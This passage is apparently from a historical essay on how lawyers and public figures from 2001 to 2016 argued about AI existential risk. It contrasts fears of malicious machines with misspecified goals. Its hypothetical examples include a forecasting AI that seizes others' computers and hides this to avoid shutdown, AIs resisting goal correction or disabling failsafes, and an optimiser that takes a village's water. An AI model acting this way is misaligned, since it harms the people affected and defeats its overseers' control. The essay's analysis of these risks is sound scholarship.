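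McGinnis had one writer who could support his diagnosis, and he put that writer in a footnote. He quoted no source saying that strong AI will necessarily be malevolent. He wrongly attributed that view to Joy, and his own summary of Joy contradicts the attribution.

### The argument from evolution

McGinnis argued, as Yudkowsky had, that people put themselves and their relatives first because evolution favoured animals that did. Since AI will not come directly from biological evolution, or necessarily from any process like it, he concluded that it is a mistake to assume AI must have "the all-too-human qualities that seek to evade constraints and take power". He took the biology from Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal* and the warning against projecting human traits on to AI from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

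This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever mind must be selfish, but showing that AI is not "necessarily" dangerous does not show that it is safe. If one advanced AI in ten turned out to be dangerous, McGinnis's claim would still be true, and a sensible government would still be concerned. He made a similar slip when he wrote that the existential threat "can be dissolved" if there is a substantial possibility of building friendly AI. An 80 per cent chance is substantial, but it leaves a 20 per cent chance of failure. He may only have meant that a good chance of success removes the case for a ban. That claim is easier to defend, though it depends on what a ban would achieve.

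A bigger difficulty is that a machine can acquire both of the qualities he listed without having evolved, as the cleaning robot did when it locked the door. Suppose that a government builds the kind of AI he hoped for, which forecasts disasters, and scores it by the share it predicts. The program calculates that it will predict 60 per cent with its own hundred computers and 75 per cent if it breaks into a hundred more. Unless the score penalizes the break-in, the program will choose it. If its operators would shut it down on finding out, a plan that hides the break-in will also score better than one that reports it. A program that followed such a plan would evade a constraint and take power only because doing so raised its score.

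Yudkowsky had described this pattern in 2001 as "convergent subgoals". Such subgoals could lead an AI to turn the whole solar system, people included, into computing hardware. Even if the last few tonnes would help its goal only slightly, the AI would convert them unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

Yudkowsky did not think this made friendly AI impossible. A subgoal cannot override the goal it serves, so an AI whose final goal includes human welfare would not use people as raw material. His reassurance depends on getting the final goal right. McGinnis drew on the chapter about human traits that AI might lack but never mentioned the section on convergent subgoals. His argument from evolution therefore addresses power-seeking as an evolved trait, but not as a subgoal.

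### What McGinnis conceded

McGinnis left open the possibility of malevolent AI and suggested two ways it might arise. Researchers might copy some aspects of evolution in "a kind of tournament of creation", where versions of an AI progress by defeating other versions. He granted that one might expect more existential threats from this approach. He also wrote that malevolence, or at least a will to power, might emerge unplanned from a particular line of research.

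In the tournament, researchers let a thousand versions of a program compete, copy the hundred highest scorers with small changes, and repeat the process. If a version wins by sabotaging its rivals, the researchers will copy the sabotage too. After enough rounds, they may unintentionally breed a program that is very good at sabotage.

Yudkowsky had considered both possibilities and took the first more seriously. He denied that anyone needed evolution to create AI. But he thought that directed evolution would make friendliness harder to achieve, and that it would catch up with deliberate design once computing power became plentiful enough. A project that skimped on safety would then finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. He was more dismissive of the idea that bad motives might simply emerge, and asked anyone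 who proposed it to explain specifically how that would happen. McGinnis relied on Yudkowsky's text but was more cautious than him on this point.

These concessions weaken McGinnis's claim that the existential fear is a conceptual error. If malevolence might arise from a tournament or a line of research, the fear is a judgement about probability. He could still have argued that the probability was low, but he gave no estimate and moved on to a third possibility, that AI without human motives might be indifferent to people.

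McGinnis described the danger of mistaken goals, or something very close to it. He wrote that an AI without human motives might solve problems in ways that harmed people unless someone programmed it otherwise, and he called this "the greatest problem" with such an AI. So he knew the better version of the worry, but he gave it only one paragraph.

### Curing indifference

The rest of McGinnis's optimism depends on his claim in that paragraph that indifference is "much more easily cured" than innate malevolence, because programmers can make AI weigh human values in its decisions. "The key," he wrote, "will be to assure such programming."

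It is plausible that indifference would be easier to cure than malice. A malevolent machine would want to keep its malice, whereas an indifferent one lacks human values but has no motive opposed to them. Curing indifference could still be very hard, however. An indifferent machine might not accept the cure, because keeping its present goal would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom later described this as an intermediate aim, and Yudkowsky had already listed it among the convergent subgoals that designers should try to avoid. The cure is easiest before the machine becomes capable, but that is also when the programmers have the least evidence about what they have left out.

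The footnotes show how McGinnis came to this confidence. He cited *Creating Friendly AI* by section number, from a web edition whose section numbers seem to be two lower than those in the later PDF. For example, Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quoted a remark about Congress from section 4.2.1, which is section 6.2.1 in the PDF. If the same difference applies to McGinnis's footnote about indifference, it cites a section about "non-malicious" mistakes. Yudkowsky used this term for cases where a system fails to achieve its own goals. In an example from the previous section, an AI that wants to avoid hurting people might drop a refrigerator out of a third-storey window without checking the pavement.

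Yudkowsky considered such mistakes some of the least terrifying, because an AI that makes one will recognise the result as undesirable, trace the cause and correct it, making the next mistake less likely. But this is true only of an AI that already cares about the people on the pavement. An indifferent AI would not count the accident as a mistake, so it would not try to correct it. If McGinnis had this section in mind, he took a reassurance about friendly AIs that make mistakes and applied it to indifferent ones.

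McGinnis claims that programmers can make AI weigh human values, and his footnote cites Yudkowsky's chapter on human traits that AI might lack. That chapter gives reasons to think that no inborn selfishness would prevent this, but it does not explain how to give AI those values. Yudkowsky left that for the next chapter, which is nearly 150 pages long.

Yudkowsky had also noticed that programmers can give a machine a goal without the reasons behind it. Someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, wants it for a reason and would not kill everyone to get it. If programmers make the proof the machine's only goal, they leave that reason out. Yudkowsky observed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed such goals, because a fixed instruction feels safer than one that depends on context. A programmer who wants a machine to "weigh human values"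 will have to give it more specific instructions, and may lose the context in the same way.

In fairness to McGinnis, Yudkowsky is often optimistic in the same text. He thought it obvious that a superintelligent AI would not make the blatant mistakes of the usual disaster stories, although he warned readers not to plan on that assumption. He expected friendliness to take at most a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of an AI, but added that it might demand great depth of understanding. A law professor who read this in 2010 could reasonably conclude that the problem was solvable, but not that anyone had solved it.

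McGinnis also gave two different definitions of friendly AI, the kind he wanted. In one footnote, it is AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom "through either malevolence or stupidity". In another, it is AI that "will not autonomously decide to harm humans". Both definitions suit a world in which malice is the main danger. The disaster forecaster that breaks into other people's computers might satisfy both, since it is neither malevolent nor stupid. If the computers it took were running a hospital, it could harm the patients without deciding to, because it never considered them.

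### Why he rejected a ban

McGinnis pointed out that giving up a technology requires legal prohibitions, and he considered who would obey them. Most of his case against relinquishment rests on this kind of argument, not on character.

McGinnis thought nations were unlikely to give up AI on their own, because computing had become essential to defence. He argued that everyone would be worse off if the United States did so. In his view, America gains more than other countries from a peaceful and prosperous world, so it has a reason to bear the burden of keeping the peace. If America gave up AI, he argued, rogue nations would find AI more attractive. The alternative was a treaty, which would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk such states out of nuclear weapons, and he thought international institutions could not verify even a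 nuclear ban.

McGinnis expected limits on AI to be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb uses few technologies, and building one takes large facilities and a state's resources. Strong AI might be reached by many routes, some of them still undiscovered, and researchers could work on it in a college or even "in a garage". For the same reason, a government could not enforce a ban on its own residents, who could make a great deal of money from their discoveries.

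The remaining option was Joy's oath for scientists, which McGinnis called his principal idea for carrying out relinquishment. McGinnis argued that many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's predictions. Governments would not let their own scientists keep it, and private industry would pay others to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep it could not be sure how, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. These are strong objections to an oath, but Joy had also asked for inspections on an unprecedented scale, which he admitted would be difficult.

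Yudkowsky had already made this argument in 2001. He wrote that computing power would keep growing regardless of the law, until AI came within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He also objected to Joy's habit of writing that "we" must give up these technologies, because he thought a humanity united enough to do that could more easily have ended world hunger.

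McGinnis's point that AI could be developed in a garage has aged worse than the rest of his argument. Companies now train the most capable systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and inspectors can find these buildings. McGinnis allowed for this when he limited his point about domestic enforcement to "current levels of technology". Many routes may still lead to strong AI, and its military value still discourages honest disclosure.

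McGinnis's argument about rivalry also has a weak point. His warning that a ban would empower "the worst nations on earth" assumes that an AI serves whoever builds it. That assumption is fair for drones but less safe for strong AI, if the danger is that builders will fail to give it the goals they intended. A hostile state would not gain a weapon by building an AI it could not control, and a friendly state that hurried to build one first might make the same mistake.

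### Grants for friendly AI

McGinnis wanted the American government to support friendly AI as it supports medical research through the National Institutes of Health. There, panels of scientists review proposals and the agency funds the best of them. For AI, panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects designed both to advance the technology and to give it suitable safeguards. The programme would begin as something "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow once it had shown results.

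McGinnis chose grants because he thought the government did not know enough for anything else. It could not write a clear list of requirements for a friendly AI project or describe the finished product. That ruled out detailed regulation and made prizes difficult, because a prize works best when the sponsor can set a measurable goal. Grants were still workable because a panel can compare proposals without knowing what the final answer looks like.

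The grants were meant to give AI from the friendly programme a head start. If it stayed ahead in computing power, people could use it to find defences against more dangerous kinds. McGinnis admitted that this was not guaranteed to succeed. The plan is also harder to defend if a few people with little money can build strong AI in a garage, because some of them will never apply for a grant and a modest programme may not stay ahead of them.

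McGinnis also supported AI because it could help society judge every other technology. He compared it to a fire alarm. When people first built the machines that may have begun to warm the earth, hardly anyone recognised the risk, and he expected biotechnology and nanotechnology to develop much faster. The military was already collecting more drone data than it could analyse. AI could sort the growing mass of information, test more hypotheses, and improve forecasts of earthquakes, storms and asteroids. Better forecasts would also calm unjustified fears, which he thought might hold back useful inventions. He expected these benefits only insofar as AI "remains beneficent".

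McGinnis thought his policy differed somewhat from that of the Singularity Institute, which published *Creating Friendly AI*. As he read it, the institute wanted the government not to intervene, while he wanted the government to help friendly AI beat its rivals. The difference was small, since Yudkowsky had recommended "selective support", which means choosing a preferred technology and trying to speed it up. McGinnis in effect proposed doing this with public money.

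The real disagreement between Yudkowsky and McGinnis was about committees. Yudkowsky doubted that a board of distinguished elderly scientists could solve the problem of friendliness when nobody expected such a board to solve the problem of AI. He had in mind a board that could impose its ideas on every project, but McGinnis's proposed panels could only refuse funding. If a panel backs the wrong theory, it wastes some money, but other researchers can still pursue better ones. Because a panel can only withhold funding, it also can't stop a reckless project that has its own money.

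Yudkowsky also made a stronger version of the argument from ignorance. He compared a law requiring friendly AI to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is built from separate, self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea, he argued, would write code that only looked modular. He expected Congress to choose rules that sounded strict but would fail, such as unbreakable laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. In an exchange of messages that May, he challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate, but wanted regulation because AI would probably be unsafe without it.

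Both men worried about AI that nobody had made safe, and neither thought it had to be malicious to be dangerous. They disagreed about whether a government should start regulating before it knows what to require. McGinnis took Yudkowsky's side, and the argument has lasted. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat (2022)*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues against current regulation because regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous.

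### Which reasons need the malice account

| Reason | Does it depend on fear being about malice? | What happens if the danger is a mistaken goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI need not inherit selfishness from evolution | Yes | It removes one motive for seeking power and leaves the instrumental one |
| Programmers can cure indifference | No, but it looks minor beside malice | It becomes the main question, and needs much more evidence |
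| Rival states would gain from an American ban | No | It holds for weapons that people control, and less well for strong AI |
| Nobody could verify a treaty | No | It is unchanged |
| Researchers can work in a garage | No | It is unchanged, but it also threatens the head start |
| The government does not know what to require | No | It becomes stronger, because nobody can yet specify the right goal |
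| AI will help to assess other technologies | No | It holds only if the AI is safe |

McGinnis could have opposed a ban without mentioning malevolence. His arguments about verification, rivalry and the government's ignorance would have been enough, and someone who feared mistaken goals could accept all three. Grants for friendly AI would make even more sense to that person, since research is the obvious response to a problem nobody knows how to solve.

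McGinnis's belief that fear of AI is fear of human malice mattered more for how much he thought the government should do. He could call the threat exaggerated because he thought the fear rested on a confusion, and he could start with a small programme because he thought the remaining problem was easy. Someone who thought the main danger was AI's indifference to people, and doubted that this was easy to fix, might keep the review panels but ask for a budget closer to that of the real National Institutes of Health. They might also want conditions on projects that took no public money.

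### Robots on the battlefield

McGinnis described the fear about war as a fear of human malice, in which people will use ever more capable machines to cause ever more destruction. The United States was adding such machines quickly, going from ten Predator drones in use in 2001 to 180 by the end of 2007.

McGinnis replied that robots might temper human malevolence if they replaced soldiers. Chemical and biological weapons would become less useful, because they do not work on robots. Armies often kill to protect their own troops, so a country with only robots at risk could use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons more often. The law of war could also hold an army to a higher standard if its robots distinguished civilians from fighters better than other weapons do. He also thought robotic weapons favour technologically advanced countries, above all the United States, which he considered a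 benefit for anyone who regards America as the best available enforcer of peaceful conduct.

The last point will not persuade people who see American power differently, and other countries can buy or copy robots. A government that risks only machines may also be more willing to fight. But the argument about non-lethal force holds despite these objections, and it addresses a fear that people had.

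McGinnis saw that building military AI might conflict with building friendly AI. He answered that robotic weapons do not require strong AI, and that if competition did push countries towards strong AI, the United States would have powerful reasons to restrain its own machines. He did not connect this competition with the tournament of creation he had described three pages earlier, though rival armies that kept whichever AI defeated the others would be running a very similar tournament.

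## AI as one catastrophe among several: Richard Posner and Grant Wilson, 2004–2013

McGinnis wrote about AI on its own. Other lawyers included it in lists of disasters that could kill millions of people, or everyone, and wrote far more about the other items.

### Posner's robots

Posner (2004), in *Catastrophe*, asked what governments should do about disasters that are improbable but could end civilisation. Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge who taught at the University of Chicago and was known for applying economics to law. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review for economists, wrote that Posner divided such disasters into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, unintended consequences of productive activity, and attacks by malevolent people. Posner then analysed one of each kind: an asteroid strike, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism.

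Posner did not include superintelligent machines among his four main catastrophes. According to Parson, he quickly dismissed them, along with self-replicating nanomachines, because they would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats. The publisher's description of his book, as Schweitzer Online (2004) reproduced it, listed robots last among possible extinction events, after the word "even". The remedies that Mises Daily attacked as statist were for the four main catastrophes. They included more money for NASA to watch for asteroids and a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of risky experiments.

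Reviewers still noticed the robots. Slate's *Risky Business* quoted a sentence in which superintelligent robots may "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", using mind control to prevent any revolt, as in *The Matrix*. The sentence gives no motive, and a machine that needed people out of its way might lock them up without hating them. It is still closer to the malice account than anything in Joy's or McGinnis's reasoning, since keeping slaves suggests a wish to dominate. The Harvard Crimson quoted the same words and hinted at rebellion by writing that the robots might "turn on their human creators".

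In *Anti-Prognostication*, a law review note on the book, Stone (2005) reported Posner's view that science fiction sometimes exaggerates the dangers of science. Posner nevertheless referred to a film in his own description of the robots.

### Counting expected deaths

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a possible loss by its probability and compares the result with the cost of prevention. Parson gave figures for a new particle collider that opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared it might produce a "strangelet", a particle that would convert the matter around it until the earth was a sphere about 100 metres across. One team of physicists put the chance at no more than one in 500 million a year, and another at no more than one in 500,000. With six billion people alive, those limits correspond to at most 12 and 12,000 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths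 from asteroids were between 1,000 and 10,000 a year.

The physicists could set these limits partly because cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for a very long time without destroying it. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI, but the lack of a number doesn't explain why Posner set the robots aside. He held that the method was useful even when the probabilities were little better than guesses, and he analysed abrupt global warming without estimating its probability at all. Bostrom (2009) noted that Posner also gave no figure for the risk of human extinction and rated it only as "significant".

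Their distance in time is a better reason, but a distant loss can still be large. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that AI will kill everyone within a century. The expected loss is six million deaths, or 60,000 a year. Economists usually discount future losses, but discounting this one by 3 per cent a year for forty years still leaves about 18,000 deaths a year, more than the highest figure for asteroids. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will get only sixty a year before discounting, and may reasonably worry about asteroids first. Parson complained that Posner developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly, and Posner's treatment of the robots is a good example.

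An economist can estimate the size of a loss without knowing what would cause it, but to justify spending money on prevention, they must also estimate how far a particular measure would reduce the risk. For robots, that second estimate depends on why they would be dangerous. Watching for people who want to build killer robots may reduce misuse, but it will do little about a well-meaning company that writes a bad scoring rule. Posner could leave the robots' motives vague because he seems not to have estimated what a remedy would cost.

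In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner gave AI so little attention. He guessed that this was because AI was more of an engineering problem, which better laws were unlikely to solve. That fits well with the view that the danger comes from mistaken goals, but governments can fund engineering, as McGinnis later proposed. Posner wanted a centre for assessing and responding to catastrophic risks, and such a centre could have studied AI. Peter thought the centre might at least have an incentive to take risks seriously, since it would need to justify its existence.

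Posner also doubted one supposed benefit of rapid scientific progress. David Friedman, another writer on law and economics, had suggested such progress might turn people into "more or less immortal near-gods". Posner replied that this could be a form of extinction, because we think early hominids died out rather than became us. By that reasoning, the merger with machines that Kurzweil and More welcomed counts as a harm.

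In 2008 Posner wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Oxford book that also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. He found it odd that people did not call an asteroid strike an environmental catastrophe, although it would probably change the climate abruptly (Posner, 2008). He preferred to group disasters by how much harm they could do, regardless of field.

### Wilson's list of dangers

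Grant Wilson cited both of those chapters in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, a 2013 article in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*. Wilson was a law graduate who worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He proposed a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI that would cover both existential risks and "global catastrophic risks", whose damage need not be permanent. As a rough guide to what counts as a global catastrophe, he repeated one expert's view that 10,000 deaths would be too few and ten million would be enough.

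Wilson thought AI belonged in the treaty even if the chance of disaster was "enormously low". He listed different kinds of danger from AI in about a page.

| Danger on Wilson's list | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers depart from the principles of friendly AI | Misuse or carelessness | He does not give the developers' motives |
| AI suffers a "mechanical failure" | Malfunction | The machine does not work as its designers intended |
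| Errors or viruses affect AI that manages weapons or transport | Malfunction and dependence | People rely on a machine that stops doing its job |
| AI alters its own programming | Neither account by itself | It makes any other fault harder to predict |
| A programming error commands AI to destroy humanity | Mainly the goal account | The order is destructive, but it comes from a mistake |
| "Benevolent" goals conflict with human interests | Goal account | The goal leaves out something people care about |
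| AI competes with people for scarce resources | Competition | He attributes it to evolution and self-preservation |
| People choose to transfer themselves to machines | Neither account | People bring it about deliberately |

The programming error is the hardest to classify. If a programmer means to give a medical robot one point for every life it saves but types a minus sign, the robot will look for ways to let patients die, and an onlooker will think it malicious. But the robot has no grudge against the patients and is carrying out its objective competently. The bug is in the objective itself, which makes this an extreme case of goal misspecification.

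Wilson gave the conflict between "benevolent" goals and human interests half a sentence and no example. He gave competition a little more space, but his appeal to evolutionary pressures is open to McGinnis's reply that AI need not evolve. He could have avoided that reply by pointing out that resources help with almost any goal. His conclusion mentions only a superintelligent machine that might "outcompete humans or be programmed to act maliciously". It omits the danger of well-meant goals and traces the malice to whoever programs the machine.

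### A treaty for three technologies

Wilson argued that the rules had to be global because a scientist can leave a country that forbids an experiment. Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human, had threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson also feared that countries racing one another would sacrifice safety for speed, and that rogue states would be the only ones with dangerous technologies if all other countries showed restraint. McGinnis had cited the same fear of rogue states to argue against giving up AI.

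Wilson wanted the treaty to be based on a binding version of the precautionary principle. Many existing agreements only discourage governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but his would require them to act. An international body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If so, states might have to regulate or even prohibit it, and its supporters might have to rebut the concern before continuing.

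This part of the treaty could guard against a misspecified goal. McGinnis had argued that the government should stick to grants because nobody could say exactly what a safe AI would look like. Under Wilson's rule, the same ignorance would count against the developer, who could not show that the machine's goal included everything important. For superintelligent AI this might amount to a ban, which Wilson accepted as one possible response to a risk that nobody can quantify.

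He also suggested that states take inexpensive precautions against the worst case when research cannot establish how likely it is. His example was an approved failsafe for any superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons. This is the only safeguard he designed specifically for AI, and it works best against malfunctions. A machine with a bad goal may have a reason to disable the failsafe, just as the cleaning robot had a reason to lock the door. The rule also would not cover a superintelligent machine running a paperclip factory unless the machine gained control over weapons.

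The experts would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They could require permits and impact statements, and punish violations even if no one had been hurt, whereas liability normally requires harm. Lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would sit alongside the scientists. States could overrule the body by a majority or two-thirds vote.

Wilson also wanted a court. His reason was the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, whose opponents feared an accident of the kind Posner had analysed. An American appeals court dismissed one case because the plaintiff had shown only "potential adverse consequences" and not a credible threat of harm. American courts also tend to expect expert evidence to be testable and widely accepted, but nobody can test a prediction of extinction. Wilson proposed either national "science courts", an idea about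 which Posner had been ambivalent, or an international court open to ordinary citizens. Judges would have to consider minority scientific opinions. That would have helped people who worried about misspecified goals in 2013, since they were in a minority and had no disaster to cite as evidence.

Wilson also wanted to involve the public through a comment period before major decisions, annual safety reports, and observers at meetings, like those at conferences on endangered species. These measures could help the experts learn what people value and how much risk they will accept, but are less likely to reveal what a programmer has left out of a particular machine's objective.

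Wilson wrote most of the remaining rules with germs in mind. Scientists would take compulsory training, such as lessons in preventing escapes for people who work with engineered viruses. They would also follow a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it, as American lawyers must. The code resembles Joy's oath, but a professional body would enforce it. Laboratories doing dangerous work would register and open their records to inspectors, on the model of an American law about food facilities. Laboratories holding the deadliest engineered pathogens would have to meet the highest biological containment standard. Machines that make DNA would carry electronic locators and block the production of dangerous sequences. Experts could also require scientists to remove sensitive details from their papers, as an American advisory board had recently recommended for research on a bird flu virus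 engineered to spread among ferrets.

A list of forbidden sequences is useful because an inspector can recognise a deadly virus from its genes. A list of forbidden goals is much harder to write, because a goal such as "Collect as much litter as possible" would pass almost any screening. The problem appears only when the floor is clean and the robot still has fifty minutes left.

Locks are similarly limited. They can contain a virus that a laboratory never wants to release, but the owners of a machine with a badly chosen goal may release it themselves because it did well in tests. Wilson wanted some laboratories to install firewalls, which do apply to AI, but he meant them to keep thieves out. Censoring publications could make matters worse, since an outsider who reads the robot's scoring rule might think of the vase. But openness might also help a careless rival build something more powerful.

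Wilson concentrated on biology because he considered bioengineering the only one of the three technologies that posed an immediate catastrophic risk. His review of existing law covered only bioengineering because international law hardly touched the other two. He also made the treaty easy to amend, but an amendment helps only if someone notices that the original rules do not fit.

### Lerner and "hostile artificial intelligence"

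Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, opposed global solutions of this kind and discussed his argument at a conference in Arizona in 2016. The title of his paper, *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner 2018), comes from the Bible story in which God confuses the languages of people building a tower to heaven and scatters them. Lerner read the story as suggesting that humanity is better off divided.

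Lerner rejected the idea that a threat to the whole world calls for global governance, by which he meant countries giving up some of their sovereignty. He wrote that people made the same argument about "killer asteroids, runaway global warming, or hostile artificial intelligence". He thought global governance was probably infeasible, and that it would encourage groupthink, lose the benefits of countries trying different approaches, and weaken the political accountability that nation-states provide. He feared most that a global sovereign with modern technology and a "crusading faith to save Mankind" would threaten humanity more than nations do.

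Lerner's objections do not depend on the word "hostile", since he applied the same general objections to asteroids and climate change, which have no motives. He did not say in that passage that any particular writer feared hostile machines, so the phrase is a careless label and not a clear misattribution. It is still a surprising choice, because he had read Bostrom, whose usual example of dangerous AI was a machine that makes paperclips. Lerner quoted Bostrom's definition of existential risk and called his writing on the term insightful, but preferred the looser phrase "existential threat" for anything that endangers life or civilisation.

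Lerner complained that the case for global governance breaks down when one considers how much the threats differ, but his own case for redundancy breaks down for the same reason. It depends on whether the world needs one success or has to avoid one failure. If ten countries each have an even chance of deflecting an asteroid, and their attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only one in 1,024, which is a strong argument for redundancy. But if ten countries each build a superintelligent machine, one bad goal may be enough to cause a disaster, and every extra project adds to the risk. Rival machines might protect people from the dangerous one, unless their builders had all made the same mistake.

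Groupthink is a more serious problem for Wilson. If his experts accepted a wrong theory of how to specify goals and every country had to follow it, every laboratory would make the same error. Separate national regulators would be more likely to disagree, and one of them might find the fault. Accountability is a less convincing argument for national control of AI, because people in Kenya cannot vote out an American government that licensed a dangerous machine, even if the machine would kill them too.

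Lerner's argument concerns the possible malice of human rulers. Wilson's expert body would fall short of a world government, because a majority of states could overrule it. But it would have authority over research in every member state, so someone who distrusts distant officials would have reason to object to it however the machines behaved.

### A model borrowed from biology

Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, defended a single set of rules by arguing that different technologies raise many of the same policy problems. They added geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, to the list. They were right that the technologies share some problems, since people can develop them in many countries and a government that acts alone may only move the work elsewhere. But AI was already an awkward fit when Wilson and Baum looked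 for an organisation to sponsor the treaty. It lay outside the World Health Organization's public health mandate and seemed to lie outside the UN Environment Programme's mandate too. They concluded that a new body might be best.

The technologies differ most in what makes them safe. The designers of the cleaning robot could have followed the treaty's laboratory rules by registering their building, completing their training, locking the doors and removing sensitive details from their paper. They could have passed an inspection, and the robot would still have emptied its bin onto its first customer's floor. An impact statement might have prevented this, but only if somebody had asked what the robot would do after it finished cleaning.

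Wilson could propose these safeguards without believing in malicious machines. He briefly included mistaken goals on his list, but he borrowed most of his detailed safeguards from a technology whose main dangers are escape, theft and deliberate release. Joy had grouped the same three fields in 2000 because he feared things that copy themselves, and containment makes sense for those. Posner's grouping by the size of the loss can help a government decide how much to spend on AI, but a regulator would still have to work out what to inspect. For a misspecified goal, the regulator would have to examine the machine's objective and how it behaves in situations its designers did not plan for, and would find no guidance on how to do that in Posner's discussion of asteroids or Wilson's of viruses.

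## Public warnings about AI and the replies to them, 2014–2016

In 2014 the argument moved from law reviews to newspapers, television and popular websites. Famous people warned that AI could end humanity, and well-known researchers told the public not to worry. Many people on both sides had heard of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but fewer discussed its contents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that when Elon Musk cited the book, commentators echoed or dismissed his worry instead of looking up his source. MIRI expected most readers to remember only that Stephen Hawking found AI scary.

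### What the warners feared

The physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote the first of these warnings, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014). They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. If a superior alien civilisation sent a text message saying it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would probably do more than promise to leave the lights on, but that was more or less how the world was treating AI.

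The scientists gave the aliens in this comparison no motive, though readers used to alien films will picture an invasion. The scientists were complaining about a lack of preparation, and sensible people would prepare for visitors whose intentions they didn't know. They wanted more research, which they said hardly anyone was doing outside a few small non-profit institutes.

Hawking gave a fuller explanation to the BBC that December. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* reported him saying that AI "would take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), a blog post, quotes the rest of his reasoning, that people are limited by slow biological evolution and so "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". This is the danger of competition, which Joy had taken from Moravec. AI could displace people without hating them, as placental mammals displaced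 marsupials.

Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, guessed in a talk at MIT in October 2014 that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. He was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, so that people would not "do something very foolish". He then said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure that he can control it (Salon, 2014).

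Musk compared AI to a demon, which suggested malice more openly than the other warnings did. But the man in his story fails because he trusts his precautions too much, and Musk's word "foolish" also describes a mistake. He did not explain why an AI would resemble a demon. From this answer alone, a listener could not tell whether he feared hatred or bad engineering, and an official would not know what overseers should look for.

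Russell gave a reason the following month in "Of Myths and Moonshine", an essay for the website Edge. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Within a day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell conceded that many arguments about AI were unconvincing, including some about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil. His own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", in a passage that MIRI quoted at length. By quality he meant how well a decision serves an objective that people have presumably written.

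Russell saw two problems with this. The objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will seek survival and resources because these help it achieve its objective, as Omohundro and Bostrom had argued. He added that in optimisation, a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

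A program might run a bottling plant on a river, with the objective of filling as many bottles as possible. Each hour 100 tonnes of water arrive, and the program controls how much the plant uses and how much flows on to a village. One tonne fills 1,000 bottles. The village's share is not part of the objective, so leaving it 20 tonnes would only reduce output by 20,000 bottles an hour. The program therefore uses all 100 tonnes, and the village gets none. If the owners add a rule that the village must have 20 tonnes, the program will leave exactly 20, even in a dry summer when the village needs 30.

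Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always". If the plant had its own well, the program would not need the village's water. The problem arises when the objective and something the designers left out depend on the same resource, and a more capable system can find more uses for every resource. Russell compared the result to the stories of the genie, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. McGinnis had used the apprentice in 2010 to illustrate a fear that he attributed to malevolence.

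Russell proposed a different remedy from Musk's. He wanted researchers to change their own aim, from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected, given what AI could do for people. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by a Cambridge research centre, repeats his comparison with nuclear fusion, where containment is an integral part of the research. The two proposals did not necessarily conflict, since an agency could inspect finished products and leave research alone. But a critic who assumed that everyone worried about AI wanted to regulate research would have been wrong about Russell.

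### Films and headlines

Hawking and his co-authors opened their article with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, to stop readers from dismissing the subject as fiction. The Independent (2014) named the film and Hawking in its headline but not Russell, the only AI researcher of the four. A blogger reposted the article's ending under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, although the scientists had written there about aliens, not the AI in the *Terminator* films.

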